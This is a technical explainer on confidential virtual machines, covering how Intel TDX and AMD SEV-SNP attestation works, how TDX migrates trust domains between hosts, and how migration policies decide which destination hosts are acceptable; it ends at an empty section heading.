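# Live migration, snapshotting and re-attestation of confidential virtual machines

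## Why moving a confidential VM unsettles its attestation

A virtual machine (VM) behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with other VMs. The hypervisor, the software that runs the VMs on a server, can ordinarily read and change everything in their memory and registers. A customer who rents a VM from a cloud provider therefore has to trust the provider, its administrators and anyone who breaks into the server. A confidential VM removes most of the need for this trust. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and saved registers with keys that the hypervisor never holds. It also produces an attestation report that lets a remote customer work out what software the VM started with and what hardware protects it. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain (TD). AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure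 Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

An attestation report describes a VM on a particular server at a particular moment. Cloud providers move VMs between servers, replace the firmware underneath them, and sometimes save them and resume them later. A customer who checked the report at the start and then handed over a secret may be relying on a description that is no longer accurate.

### What the hardware protects, and what it leaves to the host

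Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both assume a hostile host. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) lists possible attackers that include the hypervisor (called the host VMM in Intel's documents), the host operating system, the BIOS, ordinary VMs and other trust domains. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), describes a similar trust boundary for AMD and also treats the provider's management software, storage and network as untrusted.

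The memory controller encrypts data before it reaches the memory chips and leaves it readable inside the processor package. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from restoring an old encrypted page or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records, for every page of physical memory, which VM owns it and the address at which that VM maps it. A VM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. In TDX, the TDX module does much of this enforcement. It is Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode and manages the trust domains.

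The host still controls the VM's resources. It decides when the VM runs and which physical memory it gets, and it carries the VM's network and disk traffic, which must be encrypted separately. It can also deny the VM resources or switch it off, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent this. Asad and colleagues assume that a hostile hypervisor can, among other things, pause, snapshot and migrate the guest at will. SEV-SNP aims to make attacks that use these powers fail, but the untrusted host still decides whether to move the VM.

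The customer must still trust the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. They must also trust whoever has physical possession of the server, because an attacker with the right equipment on the memory bus can defeat the protection. As Asad and colleagues point out, the customer is oddly trusting the cloud company to secure the building but not to operate the hypervisor. If the VM moves, the customer has to trust the physical security of every building on its route.

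### What an attestation report contains

An attestation report has four main parts: a measurement of the software at launch, the VM's settings, the versions of the TCB components, and a signature that can be traced to the chip maker.

The launch measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of what the host loaded into the VM before it started. On AMD's chips a separate small processor, the AMD Secure Processor, builds it up page by page:

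new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, page address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the result of the previous one, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. TDX computes a similar value while the host builds the trust domain (TD), and adds four run-time registers that software inside the TD can extend later.

AMD's launch measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, the first code the VM runs, and leaves out the operating system and the disk, according to *SoK*, a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025). Measured direct boot extends the measurement to the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel's command line, but not to programs that the VM fetches after boot. Even a complete measurement only identifies code and doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so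 the customer must know in advance which value to expect.

The settings include whether the host may debug the VM. This would undo the protection, so a customer should insist that debugging is off. The VM can also put 64 bytes of its choice in the report.

TCB versions are security version numbers (SVNs), which rise when a component receives a security fix. Intel can follow a serious fix with TCB recovery, after which attestation shows which platforms still run the old version. AMD's report has four TCB values: the version at the VM's launch, the version running now, the version used to derive the signing key, and the minimum version to which the platform can be rolled back. The running version and the signing key's version can differ for a while after a firmware update, because AMD needs time to make the new certificates available.

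The signature ties the report's contents to a real chip. AMD derives the usual signing key from the firmware versions and from secrets fused into the processor, so a different chip, or the same chip with different firmware, signs with a different key. Certificates link that key to AMD's root key. A cloud provider can instead use a key that AMD issues to it, and reports signed with that key do not reveal which chip produced them. Eisoldt and colleagues observe that such a key allows workloads to move within one provider. In TDX, a small protected program on the same server checks the TD's report and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. Certificates link that signature to Intel.

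Researchers have extracted the root secret behind the signing keys on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, which was enough to forge attestation reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. A relying party therefore has reason to check which generation of chip a VM moves to, as well as whether the report's signature is valid.

### One check, then the secret

The relying party is the person or service that checks the report before trusting the machine with secrets. It may hand the verification to another service, including one that the cloud provider runs, but Swidowski and colleagues insist that the customer still decides whether to trust the machine.

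In a typical exchange, the relying party sends a random number. The VM creates a key pair, hashes its public key together with that number, and puts the result in the 64 free bytes of the report. The relying party checks the certificates, signature and settings, compares the measurement with the expected value, and rejects TCB versions that are too old. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the hash shows that the key pair belongs to the machine that the report describes. The relying party then encrypts the secret to that public key and sends it. The secret may be the key to an encrypted disk, which lets the VM start its real work, or the weights of an AI model that the owner does not want the cloud provider to copy.

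The relying party often checks the VM's evidence only once, even though the VM may run for months with the secret in its memory. Nothing in the exchange triggers re-attestation, which means obtaining and checking fresh evidence, so it happens only if somebody arranges it.

The single decision to release a secret rests on several findings, and they concern different things:

| Finding | Evidence | Concerns |
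|---|---|---|
| The expected code started | Launch measurement, and run-time registers in TDX | Software |
| The VM has acceptable settings | Policy or attribute fields | Mostly software |
| The right machine holds the key | The 64 bytes chosen by the VM | Software |
| The protection has its security fixes | TCB versions | Platform |
| The chip is genuine | Signature, certificates, sometimes a chip identifier | Platform |
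| A trustworthy party has custody of the server | Nothing in the standard report | Platform |

The settings concern both the VM and its host because some of them require certain hardware features. For example, an AMD guest can be set to run only if the platform hides even the encrypted form of its memory from the hypervisor.

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, object that attestation protects customers against the host's software but doesn't show them whose data centre the host is in. They propose that cloud providers publish their processors' identifiers so that customers can look them up. Intel's documentation page has since listed a scheme for establishing who physically controls a server, called Platform Ownership Endorsement and dated December 2025. Both kinds of evidence apply only to a particular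 machine, so a customer can't rely on them after the VM moves to another one.

### How ordinary VMs move

Live migration moves a running VM to another host with only a short pause. The hypervisor first copies the VM's memory to the destination. The VM keeps writing to memory during the copy, so the hypervisor resends the pages that have changed, usually over several rounds. When few changed pages remain, it stops the VM, sends those pages and the contents of the registers, and the destination takes over. The pause, during which the VM runs on neither host, is called the blackout period. In a variant called post-copy, the VM resumes at the destination before all of its memory has arrived, and the remaining pages are sent as it needs them.

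Intel (2026) states in a draft specification for migrating trust domains that the blackout during live migration is typically shorter than the TCP timeout, so remote users should stay connected. Cold migration suspends the VM for the whole transfer, which typically takes longer than the timeout and may disconnect them.

Cloud providers want live migration because servers need maintenance and customers have contracts that promise uptime. Swidowski and colleagues list software upgrades, hardware replacement and firmware patches as reasons for migrating, and Intel adds capacity planning and load balancing. A provider that cannot migrate a VM has to either interrupt it or postpone maintenance that requires a reboot.

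The source and destination hypervisors can move an ordinary VM without involving other software. Both already have full access to the VM's state, and the customer trusts them both. They authenticate each other and open a secure channel.

### Why copying the encrypted memory fails

On AMD's hardware, an untrusted hypervisor cannot migrate a confidential VM just by copying its encrypted memory. The copied data will not decrypt in its new location, and the target machine does not have the keys, as Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik explain in *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs*, a talk from IBM Research.

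The first obstacle is that AMD's memory controller mixes the physical address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. An encrypted page copied to a new address decrypts to garbage, even within a single server, and pages moved to a new host generally land at new addresses.

The missing keys are the more basic obstacle. On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor generates a random key for each VM and never releases it in readable form. In TDX, the keys sit in the memory controllers, and a 2025 edition of Intel's migration specification rules out access by any software, including the TDX module. Each key stays on one machine. If a host could export it, a dishonest operator could do the same and decrypt the VM.

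The hypervisor can no longer read the VM's registers either, so moving them poses the same problem. A host that carries the memory pages could also leave some out or deliver an old version of one, and the VM would resume in a corrupted state.

A working transfer therefore needs a trusted component at each end. The source's component decrypts the memory and re-encrypts it under a temporary transport key. The destination's component checks and decrypts what arrives, then encrypts it under its own new memory key. The hypervisors carry the packages but cannot read them or alter them undetected. TDX follows this pattern. Moving the memory also means that someone must decide whether to trust a destination with the transport key, usually when the relying party is no longer involved.

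A confidential VM cannot be relied on to report its own migration. According to Swidowski and colleagues, a VM in TDX takes no part in its migration and is unaware of it, so nothing prompts the software inside to request a new report. Rezabek and colleagues therefore conclude that someone must tell the verifier about migrations, or the verifier must keep requesting fresh attestation, because the platform identifier in a quote belongs to one particular processor.

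### Four events that outdate a report

Moving to another host is one of several ways an attestation report can go out of date. Three others look similar from the outside but cause different problems.

After a move, the old attestation report no longer shows which processor runs the VM or which firmware versions protect it. Its evidence about the software loaded at launch still holds if the transfer reproduced the VM faithfully, so the customer must now trust the migration machinery too.

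An in-place update changes the platform without moving the VM. *x86/virt/tdx* (Gao, 2026), Linux kernel documentation dated June 2026, describes how a host can replace the TDX module in memory while trust domains keep running on it. The update should be almost invisible to the VMs and should change only the version numbers in their attestation results. The old report then no longer establishes which TCB version the VM depends on. The change will usually be an improvement, since providers update to install fixes, but the customer cannot assume so. Asad and colleagues warn that a hypervisor on an AMD platform may go back to older firmware, as long as it stays above the committed minimum version.

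Restoring a snapshot returns the VM to an earlier saved state, so the old report no longer establishes that the VM's present state includes everything it has done since the check. Intel's April 2026 draft excludes stored snapshots from TDX migration because both platforms must be running during the transfer and a stored image would bring security requirements that the design does not address. The draft suggests that a TD (a VM protected by TDX) could instead save and reload its own state, as a hibernating laptop does. The host can still keep old copies of the VM's disks, because they lie outside the protected memory.

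The last event is running two copies of the VM. Once a clone exists, the old report is no longer evidence that only one machine holds the secret. If the clone started from saved memory, it also has the private key that the VM used to receive that secret. The launch measurement cannot distinguish the copies, since it is meant to be the same for every launch of the same image. TDX migration guards against this by allowing only one of the source and destination to run afterwards, even when an error aborts the transfer.

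These events can coincide. A host that could restore a snapshot on a second server while the original was still running could move, roll back and clone the VM in one step. The events also call for different remedies. A fresh report can reveal a new chip or a new firmware version, but it does much less against rollback and cloning. The relying party's random number proves only that the report is new, so the machine's memory could still be old, and two clones could both answer the challenge correctly.

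## How Intel TDX transfers a running VM between hosts

During a TDX migration, the trusted TDX modules on the two hosts re-encrypt the TD's state, check that it arrives complete and in order, and control whether the TD may run. The hypervisors control the timing of the migration and the order in which memory is sent. Intel's April 2026 draft specification describes the procedure step by step.

Before any state moves, a helper VM on each host, called a migration TD, checks the other platform and exchanges session keys with its counterpart. For every migration, each TDX module must generate a new key to encrypt what it sends, so each direction has its own key.

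### From an empty template to a running VM

The destination hypervisor starts by creating a template TD, which has control structures but no settings, memory or virtual processors, so it cannot run.

The source module then exports the settings that cannot change after the TD launches, which Intel calls immutable state. These include the launch measurement and the attribute that controls debugging. They go first because some of them govern how the rest of the TD migrates. The source module also sends its version information so that the destination module can check compatibility. Different versions may store a TD's settings differently, so the modules exchange them in a common format. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in how the module handled an interruption while importing the immutable state.

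The hosts transfer memory next, while the TD keeps running on the source. The source hypervisor gives its module a list of up to 512 pages of 4 KB each, and the module encrypts them under the session key. At the destination, the hypervisor supplies free physical memory and the module decrypts the pages into it. The destination builds new page tables, which map the TD's addresses to physical memory, rather than receiving the source's. Its module recreates the original mapping from the address and access permissions sent with each page, which prevents a hostile host from putting a genuine page at the wrong address.

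A TD shares some memory with the host so that it can exchange data with the outside world. The host can already read these shared pages, and Wang (2021), an Intel engineer describing the planned Linux implementation, explains that the host sends them in plaintext.

When little changed memory remains to be sent, the source hypervisor stops the virtual processors and has the module pause the TD, which begins the blackout. The hypervisor sends the last changed pages and then the state that was still changing until the pause. Some of that state is TD-wide, including the four run-time measurement registers, and the rest belongs to individual virtual processors. The destination module must import the TD-wide state before it can import any virtual processor's state.

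The source module then issues a start token, an authenticated message that allows the destination to take over. The destination hypervisor commits the migration, and the TD resumes there.

Some pages may still be on the source at this point. The hypervisors can transfer them before the commit, which lengthens the blackout, or afterwards by post-copy. During post-copy, the hypervisors can put pages that the TD needs immediately in a separate queue, so that they do not wait behind less urgent pages. Once the destination has everything, its hypervisor ends the session and the source hypervisor destroys the stopped TD.

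### Bundles, streams and epochs

The modules exchange everything in migration bundles. A bundle normally contains encrypted data and metadata that the hypervisor can read but not change. The destination hypervisor needs the metadata to choose the right import function and prepare memory at the right addresses.

The modules protect bundles with AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and produces a message authentication code (MAC). Nobody can compute a valid MAC without the key, so the receiver can detect any alteration by checking it. According to a June programming reference (Intel, 2026), each bundle's metadata includes its content type, protocol version, stream, epoch and position in the stream. Each memory page also has a separate MAC that covers its contents and address. A hypervisor can add its own notes to a bundle, but the TDX module ignores them.

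AES-GCM becomes unsafe if the sender uses the same initialization vector (IV) twice under one key. TDX builds the IV from a 64-bit counter and the stream number. The counter advances even when the hypervisor discards the output, so a host cannot obtain two encryptions with the same IV by repeatedly cancelling an export.

Streams let several processor cores export and import memory at once. The bundles in each stream are numbered consecutively, and the destination module accepts them only in that order. This stops a host from delivering an old page after a newer one in the same stream, but it doesn't fix the order between streams. Suppose a page listing the users who may log in is exported on one stream, then the TD removes a user and the new version of the page is exported on another. A hostile host could deliver the old version last and so restore the removed user's access.

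Epochs prevent this. An epoch is a stretch of the migration in which any given page can cross only once, so the two versions of the list must belong to different epochs. At each boundary between epochs, the source module issues an epoch token containing the total number of bundles it has exported since the session began. The destination module accepts the token only if it has received all of them, and then rejects any bundle from an earlier epoch. The host therefore cannot deliver the old list after the new one, and it cannot omit the old list because the count would be wrong.

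The start token is a special epoch token that closes the ordered part of the migration. Before issuing it, the source module checks that the hypervisor has exported all the non-memory state and that no exported page has a newer version still waiting to be exported. The destination TD therefore cannot run if the hypervisor withholds a newer version of an exported page, because the source module won't issue the token, or if it exports that version but drops it in transit, because the destination module will reject the token.

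These checks do not force the host to send every page. Post-copy depends on sending some pages later, so for most TDs the source module issues the start token even if the hypervisor has never exported certain pages. If the host then fails to supply one of them, the TD stalls when it tries to use it, which Intel counts as denial of service. TDs that use TDX Connect, an extension that gives attached devices direct access to private memory, cannot use post-copy. The host must export all of their private memory before the start token.

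After the start token, pages can arrive in any order because the source's memory can no longer change. The destination module accepts pages only at addresses that are still empty, and it rejects any bundle that the source exported before the token. A stale copy therefore cannot overwrite a page that has already arrived.

### Tracking pages that change during the copy

The source module can only enforce the rule about newer versions if it has a record of which pages have changed. The hypervisor normally keeps this record when it migrates an ordinary VM, but here its record might be false. Intel has designed two ways for the module to detect the changes without relying on the hypervisor.

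In write-blocking export, the default method, the hypervisor calls the module to make a set of pages read-only before exporting them. Processor cores cache recent address translations, and an old entry might still allow writes, so the hypervisor must interrupt every core that is running the TD. This forces the TD to leave the core and re-enter with fresh translations. The module checks that this sequence is complete before it exports a page from a running TD.

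If the TD then tries to write to one of these pages, the write fails and control passes to the hypervisor, which asks the module to unblock the page and lets the TD try again. If the hypervisor has already exported the page, the module adds one to a count of outdated pages, and it subtracts one when the hypervisor exports the new version. The start token requires this count to be zero. To take back an exported page, the hypervisor must first send a cancellation, which removes the copy at the destination.

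The drawback is that the TD has to stop whenever it writes to a blocked page, and may have to stop again in the next round. In non-blocking export, the TD can keep writing without stopping. The processor sets a "dirty" bit in the page table when it translates an address for a write, and the module scans for these bits, clears them and gives the hypervisor a list of pages to send. Cached translations are a problem here too, because a core that already has one may write to the page without setting the bit again. The module therefore requires the same flush of cached translations before export.

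The hypervisor chooses which addresses to scan during live copying, so those scans may not cover all of the TD's private memory. The final scan, after the TD is paused, covers all of it, and the module issues the start token only after the hypervisor has exported every outdated page. A full scan of a large TD would lengthen the blackout, so the design includes optional earlier passes that mark which parts of the page table the final scan can skip.

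Non-blocking export may not be available yet. Intel's *TDX Module ABI Specification* (June 2025) contains a draft interface for it, and the April 2026 specification still describes it as unreleased and subject to change. Intel's June 2026 reference includes the scanning functions but does not commit Intel to shipping them in a product. A hypervisor can check whether the installed module supports the feature. The delay matters most for TDs that use TDX Connect, because they can migrate only by non-blocking export. In April 2026, no released method could migrate these TDs, even after their devices were detached.

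### Committing to one host

A TD must never run on two hosts at once, even if either host fails or the network loses a message. To ensure this, the source module stops allowing the TD to run on the source when it issues the start token. The destination TD can run only after its module has accepted the token and its hypervisor has committed the migration, so the TD runs on neither host in the interim.

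If the migration fails before the commit, the destination hypervisor can request an abort token from its TDX module. Producing the token puts the destination TD into a failed state in which the hypervisor can only destroy it. The source module checks the token and allows the original TD to resume. After the commit, the destination module no longer produces abort tokens, so the source cannot restart its copy.

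The MACs on the tokens depend on the session keys, so a host cannot forge an abort token or reuse one from an earlier migration. The guarantee of a single copy also depends on the migration TD, which Intel warns must never send the same key to two destinations, since a host might then be able to migrate one TD to both.

The effect of a broken connection depends on when it happens:

| When the connection fails | Source | Destination |
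|---|---|---|
| While the TD is still running on the source | The hypervisor aborts without needing a token, and the TD carries on | The hypervisor discards the unfinished TD |
| After the pause, before the start token | The hypervisor aborts without needing a token, and the TD resumes | The hypervisor discards the unfinished TD |
| After the start token, before the commit | The TD stays stopped unless an abort token arrives | The hypervisor can commit if everything required has arrived, or abort |
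| After the commit, with memory still to come | The TD cannot resume | The TD runs until it needs a missing page |
| After all memory has arrived | The TD cannot resume, and the hypervisor can destroy it | The TD runs normally |

The riskiest interval is between the start token and the commit. If the destination server crashes then, it loses the key needed to produce an abort token. The source still holds a complete copy of the TD but cannot restart it without that token, so the hypervisor can only destroy it. Letting the source restart the TD after a timeout would save it in this case, but could also leave two copies running, because the source cannot distinguish a crashed destination from one that has committed and lost its connection. Intel has chosen to risk losing the TD rather than running it twice. A hostile host can deliberately cause the same loss by withholding the tokens, but it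 could also just switch the TD off.

During post-copy, the TD has already committed to the destination while part of its memory exists only on the source. If the connection drops, the TD can continue once it returns, but if the source server crashes, those pages are lost.

### How long the copying takes

The length of the blackout depends mainly on how quickly the TD changes its memory compared with how quickly the hosts can send it. In a hypothetical example, a TD has M = 64 GB of memory, its workload changes memory at D = 1 GB/s, and the link between hosts carries B = 3.1 GB/s (roughly a 25-gigabit network connection).

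The initial round, round 0, sends all the memory and takes M/B = 20.6 seconds. Meanwhile the TD changes 20.6 GB, which becomes the work for round 1. Each round takes D/B = 0.32 times as long as the one before, so round n takes

(M/B) × (D/B)^n seconds.

| Round | Data to send | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 GB | 20.6 s |
| 1 | 20.6 GB | 6.66 s |
| 2 | 6.66 GB | 2.15 s |
| 3 | 2.15 GB | 0.69 s |
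| 4 | 0.69 GB | 0.22 s |
| 5 | 0.22 GB | 0.07 s |

The hypervisor can pause the TD before any of these rounds, and that round then becomes the main part of the blackout. Pausing before round 1 would stop the TD for almost seven seconds. Pausing before round 4 brings the blackout down to 0.22 seconds, plus the time needed for the virtual processors, the other changing state and the tokens. The whole transfer then takes about 30 seconds. A fifth round would shorten the blackout by only about 0.15 seconds.

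Migration takes longer when the TD writes to memory faster. If the TD changes 2 GB of memory per second, the blackout doesn't fall below 0.3 seconds until round 10, after almost a minute. At 2.8 GB/s, this takes until round 42. The migration then lasts three and a half minutes and sends about 650 GB, ten times the size of the TD's memory. When D equals B, every round takes 20.6 seconds and the amount left to copy never shrinks. The hypervisor must then slow the TD down, accept a long blackout, switch to post-copy or cancel the migration.

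The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every write changes a page that has not yet changed in the current round. Real programs tend to write to the same pages repeatedly, and a page that changes a thousand times in a round still needs to be resent only once. B is the speed of the slowest part of the path, so a faster network will not help if encryption takes longer than transmission.

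### Estimates of the cost of TDX

There appear to be no published timings of live migration on TDX hardware. The nearest substitute is an Intel simulation in Wang's *TDX Live Migration*, a 2021 conference presentation. Wang migrated an ordinary VM and slowed the copying by an estimate of what TDX would add. The VM had 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and the servers had a 10-gigabit connection. The VM's workload kept changing the same 600 MB of memory, at 600 MB/s. Wang added either 2,300 or 4,000 processor cycles per page to represent encryption, the switch into the TDX module and the system call.

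| Test | Total time | Blackout | Fastest memory change that could still migrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | 13.1 s | 366 ms | 1,100 MB/s |
| Ordinary VM, sending empty pages in full | 30.5 s | 355 ms | 1,100 MB/s |
| 2,300 extra cycles per page | 40.6 s | 368 ms | 900 MB/s |
| 4,000 extra cycles per page | 50.8 s | 374 ms | 800 MB/s |
| 2,300 extra cycles, four parallel channels | 34.4 s | 372 ms | 1,000 MB/s |
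| 4,000 extra cycles, four parallel channels | 37.1 s | 372 ms | 900 MB/s |

A large part of the slowdown comes from sending pages that contain only zeros, rather than from encryption. A hypervisor can skip these pages when it moves an ordinary VM, but it cannot read a TD's private pages to find them, so the simulated TDs sent every page. With the lower estimate of 2,300 cycles, sending the zero pages accounts for well over half of the extra time.

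The blackout hardly changes across the tests because the hypervisor keeps copying until it estimates that the remainder can be sent within its limit, here 300 milliseconds. Slower copying instead increases the number of rounds, which rose from 5 to 9 and then to 20 as Wang added cycles, and it prevents busier VMs from migrating at all. Four parallel channels recovered most of the lost time. Wang also repeated the test with the network limited to about 3 gigabits per second and the workload to 300 MB/s. The network was then the bottleneck, so the extra cycles made almost no difference, and all the runs that sent empty pages in full took about 87 seconds.

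For the memory size and measured speed in the table's second row, the formula predicts a migration of about a minute, but the test took half that. The workload kept changing the same 600 MB, so very little remained to send after the initial round.

These results are better evidence of the relative overheads than of how a real TD would perform. Wang's simulation slowed only page copying, so it omits the interruptions that write-blocking causes inside the TD. The test machines also used a processor that predates TDX.

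### Linux support in 2026

Linux can run TDs, but its standard code does not appear to support moving them between hosts. The relevant software is KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, and QEMU, which works with KVM to set up and manage VMs. According to Fedora's *Confidential Virtualization Host for Intel TDX*, QEMU 10.1 allows hosts with suitable Intel processors to create TDs. Migration has taken much longer than Intel expected. Wang reported having draft code and planned to submit it to KVM and QEMU in early 2022, then start work on post-copy that spring.

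A more recent set of patches, *Add TDX intra-host migration support* (Afranji, 2025), proposes code for the smaller problem of handing a TD from one VM process to another on the same server. Even these patches are unfinished, and in March Christopherson (2026), who maintains KVM's code for Intel and AMD processors, advised other developers not to review them because the next version should change significantly.

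*Improving TDX Linux integration* (Reshetova, 2026), a proposal for an October conference talk, describes big changes Intel made to TDX migration and attestation over the previous year in response to feedback from Linux developers. The new function for setting up a migration in Intel's June reference may be one of these changes. The code that eventually reaches Linux may therefore differ from the sequence in the April draft, especially in its opening steps.

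Until Linux supports TD migration, a provider that relies on standard Linux has to shut down a host's TDs when the host needs a new kernel, because it cannot move them to another host first. Linux can start a new kernel directly from the old one without a full reboot, but *Preserving TDX module during kexec with live update* (Shahar, July 2026) explains that this clears the TDX module's state and the TDs cannot resume. Providers that write their own hypervisor software do not have to wait for Linux, since the TDX module offers the same migration functions to any hypervisor.

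## How TDX decides whether a destination host is acceptable

The migration TDs on the two hosts check each other's attestation evidence against a migration policy before they exchange session keys. The policy specifies which platforms a TD may move to. The cloud provider's management software chooses the destination, and the migration TDs can refuse it but cannot choose another.

The source's migration TD therefore attests the destination, and the customer's relying party takes no part in the move. According to Intel's April 2026 draft, nobody has to attest the migrated TD again, because its first attestation report already includes a measurement of the migration TD and its policy. A customer who accepts that report accepts in advance every move the policy allows.

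The customer also relies on more than one migration TD. If a TD moves from host A to host B and later to host C, the migration TD on B checks C, and nothing on A does. Intel therefore describes the TCB of a migratable TD as extending to the whole pool of platforms, each with its own migration TD and TDX module. TDX leaves the policy for this pool to whoever writes the migration TD.

### Binding a migration TD to the customer's TD

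The customer can assess the migration TD at the start only if the host has already bound one to the customer's TD. Binding registers the migration TD with the TDX module as a service TD, Intel's term for a TD that does a job for another TD. One migration TD can serve several TDs, but according to Intel's June 2026 reference, each TD can have only one migration TD.

The host creates the customer's TD with an attribute that permits migration. It then starts a migration TD and binds it to the customer's TD, which it then finalises. From then on, attestation reports from the customer's TD include a hash that identifies the migration TD.

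A host can also pre-bind by registering the hash of a migration TD that it has not started yet. When a migration is needed, the host starts the migration TD and completes the binding, which fails if the hash does not match. The host then doesn't have to keep a migration TD running for months, although one needs few resources. The launch instructions for Intel's *MigTD*, sample code for a migration TD, give it one virtual processor and 32 MB of memory. A migration TD can shut down as soon as it has delivered the keys.

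The hash normally covers the migration TD's settings, its launch measurement and its run-time registers, one of which records the policy. However, the host can have the TDX module replace fields with zeros. The June 2026 reference lists 17 fields that a host can omit in this way. Some omissions are useful, such as omitting the measurements of the code but keeping the identity of its signer, which would allow a newer version from the same signer. But if the host omits the register that records the policy, the hash no longer commits the host to any policy. Intel recommends including the policy registers, but the host can still omit them, so a customer needs to know which fields the hash covers as well as its value.

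The migration TD needs this scrutiny because it handles the session keys. The TDX module does not let it read the customer's memory directly, but the hypervisor carries that memory encrypted under a key that the migration TD has access to. If the migration TD leaked that key to the hypervisor, it would expose the customer's whole TD.

### Mutual attestation and the exchange of keys

Intel's *Trust Domain Extension (TDX) Migration TD Design Guide* (2023) explains how two migration TDs authenticate each other. They use a variant of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In ordinary TLS, each party proves its identity with a certificate and a long-lived private key, but Intel considers it hard to provide a migration TD with such a key. Each migration TD instead creates a temporary key pair and uses attestation to vouch for it:

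1. The migration TD hashes its new public key and puts the hash in the free field of its own attestation report.
2. The hypervisor passes the report to the quoting enclave, the program that turns TDX reports into signed quotes.
3. The migration TD builds a certificate that contains the public key, the quote and a log of what it measured while starting up, and sends it to its counterpart.
4. The counterpart traces the quote's signature to Intel's root certificate, checks that Intel has not revoked any certificate on the way, and confirms that the quote contains the hash of the public key.

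Both migration TDs go through these steps, so each identifies the software and hardware at the other end. They then derive shared keys, which Intel calls migration transport keys, to encrypt the connection.

All of this traffic passes through the two hypervisors, because Intel advises against putting a full network stack in a migration TD, which would enlarge the TCB. The hypervisors can drop or delay messages but cannot read them or impersonate either party. In Intel's sample code, the attempt fails if the hosts have not set up the connection within eight seconds.

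The check depends on the root certificate being genuine, because a hypervisor that could supply its own certificate could also supply forged quotes that chain back to it. The guide therefore includes Intel's root certificate in the migration TD's measured configuration, so substituting another would change the measurement.

The policy check comes next. In the 2023 guide, it is a separate step after the connection is open, while in the sample code a failed policy check can abort the handshake itself. The order makes little difference to security, because the migration TDs must not exchange session keys until both steps have succeeded.

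Each migration TD then reads an encryption key from its own TDX module and sends it over the protected connection to its counterpart, which writes it to the other TDX module as the decryption key. Each module can then decrypt what the other encrypts. The migration TDs also agree on a version of the migration protocol, preferably the newest that both modules support, and write it to the modules. A single connection can serve several TDs moving between the same two hosts.

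Intel's documents are inconsistent about what generates the session keys. In the glossary of the April 2026 draft and one passage of the 2023 guide, the source's migration TD generates a single key, but in the chapters of the April draft that set out the procedure, each TDX module generates its own. The glossary entry is probably left over from an earlier design.

The TDX module generates a new key every time the migration TD reads one, but it cannot track where a key goes after that. It relies on the migration TD to erase each key after sending it once, so that no two destinations receive the same key.

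### What a migration policy can require

The 2023 guide makes the cloud provider responsible for most of the policy. The exceptions are compatibility rules from the TDX specification, such as the requirement that the destination support the processor features the TD uses. A migration TD can check these rules to catch problems early, but the TDX module makes similar checks when it imports the TD.

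The provider's rules can draw on most of the evidence in the counterpart's quote and startup log:

| Evidence about | What a policy can require |
|---|---|
| Platform | Minimum SVNs for microcode and other low-level TCB components, set separately for each processor model |
| TDX module | A minimum SVN, or a particular version, measurement or signer |
| Quoting enclave | A particular signer and product, and a minimum SVN |
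| Counterpart migration TD | The same code, or a minimum SVN |
| Counterpart's policy | The same policy |
| Certificates | An expiry time within a given range |

The destination must have the same policy as the source because the destination's migration TD will decide whether to allow the next move. Without this rule, a TD could move from a host with a strict policy to one that would then let it migrate anywhere.

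None of these properties identifies the server's owner or location, so a genuine, fully updated server controlled by an attacker can satisfy the policy. A provider can add its own rules, which could restrict moves to servers it has registered, but the guide does not define these extensions.

### An example policy applied to two hosts

Policies are written in JSON. Each rule consists of a property, an operation such as "equal" or "greater-or-equal", and a reference value. The reference value can be "self", which means that the counterpart must match the migration TD's own value. To set minimum versions for a processor model, a provider needs to know which versions Intel currently considers up to date, which Intel publishes through an online service.

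The guide reproduces the data for one processor model from December 2023. Up to date then meant an SVN of 3 for the TDX module, 6 for the microcode that protects TDs and 11 for the provisioning certification enclave, which certifies the quoting enclave's signing key. A provider could turn the first two numbers into this rule:

```
"tdxtcbcomponents": {
  "operation": "array-greater-or-equal",
  "reference": [3,0,6,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0]
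}
```

The 16 positions correspond to TCB components, most of which are unused on this model. Suppose that the policy also requires an SVN of at least 11 for the certification enclave, an SVN of at least 13 for the migration TD (a figure from one of Intel's samples) and an identical policy on the other side. A TD's current host then considers two destinations of this model:

| Requirement | Host A | Host B |
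|---|---|---|
| TDX module SVN at least 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Microcode SVN at least 6 | 6 | **5** |
| Certification enclave SVN at least 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Migration TD SVN at least 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Identical policy | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |

Host B has a newer TDX module than host A, but this does not make up for its old microcode, because the rule compares each component separately. When the migration TD on host A refuses host B, it reports a policy failure to its hypervisor. In Intel's sample code, the migration TD on host B detects only an aborted connection. Neither TDX module receives a key from the other side, so the hypervisor cannot force the migration, and the TD keeps running on host A.

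Suppose host B already runs some TDs and the provider wants to move them off to fix the microcode. Intel notes that fixes at this level take effect only after the platform restarts. Authentication is mutual, and the published format does not distinguish between a host sending a TD and one receiving it. If host A applies the same minimum to host B, it will refuse B's TDs, and the provider will have to shut them down. A provider can avoid this by updating its hosts before it raises the minimum, or by writing a migration TD that applies stricter rules to destinations than to sources.

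Intel's sample policies would cause a similar problem. Intel's guide recommends that a destination of the same model be at least as secure as the source, but the samples use "equal" or "array-equal" for almost everything. Taken literally, they would stop a TD from moving to a host with newer firmware, which is one of the main reasons for migrating. The samples are better treated as illustrations of the format than as policies to copy.

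### The sample code is not a finished product

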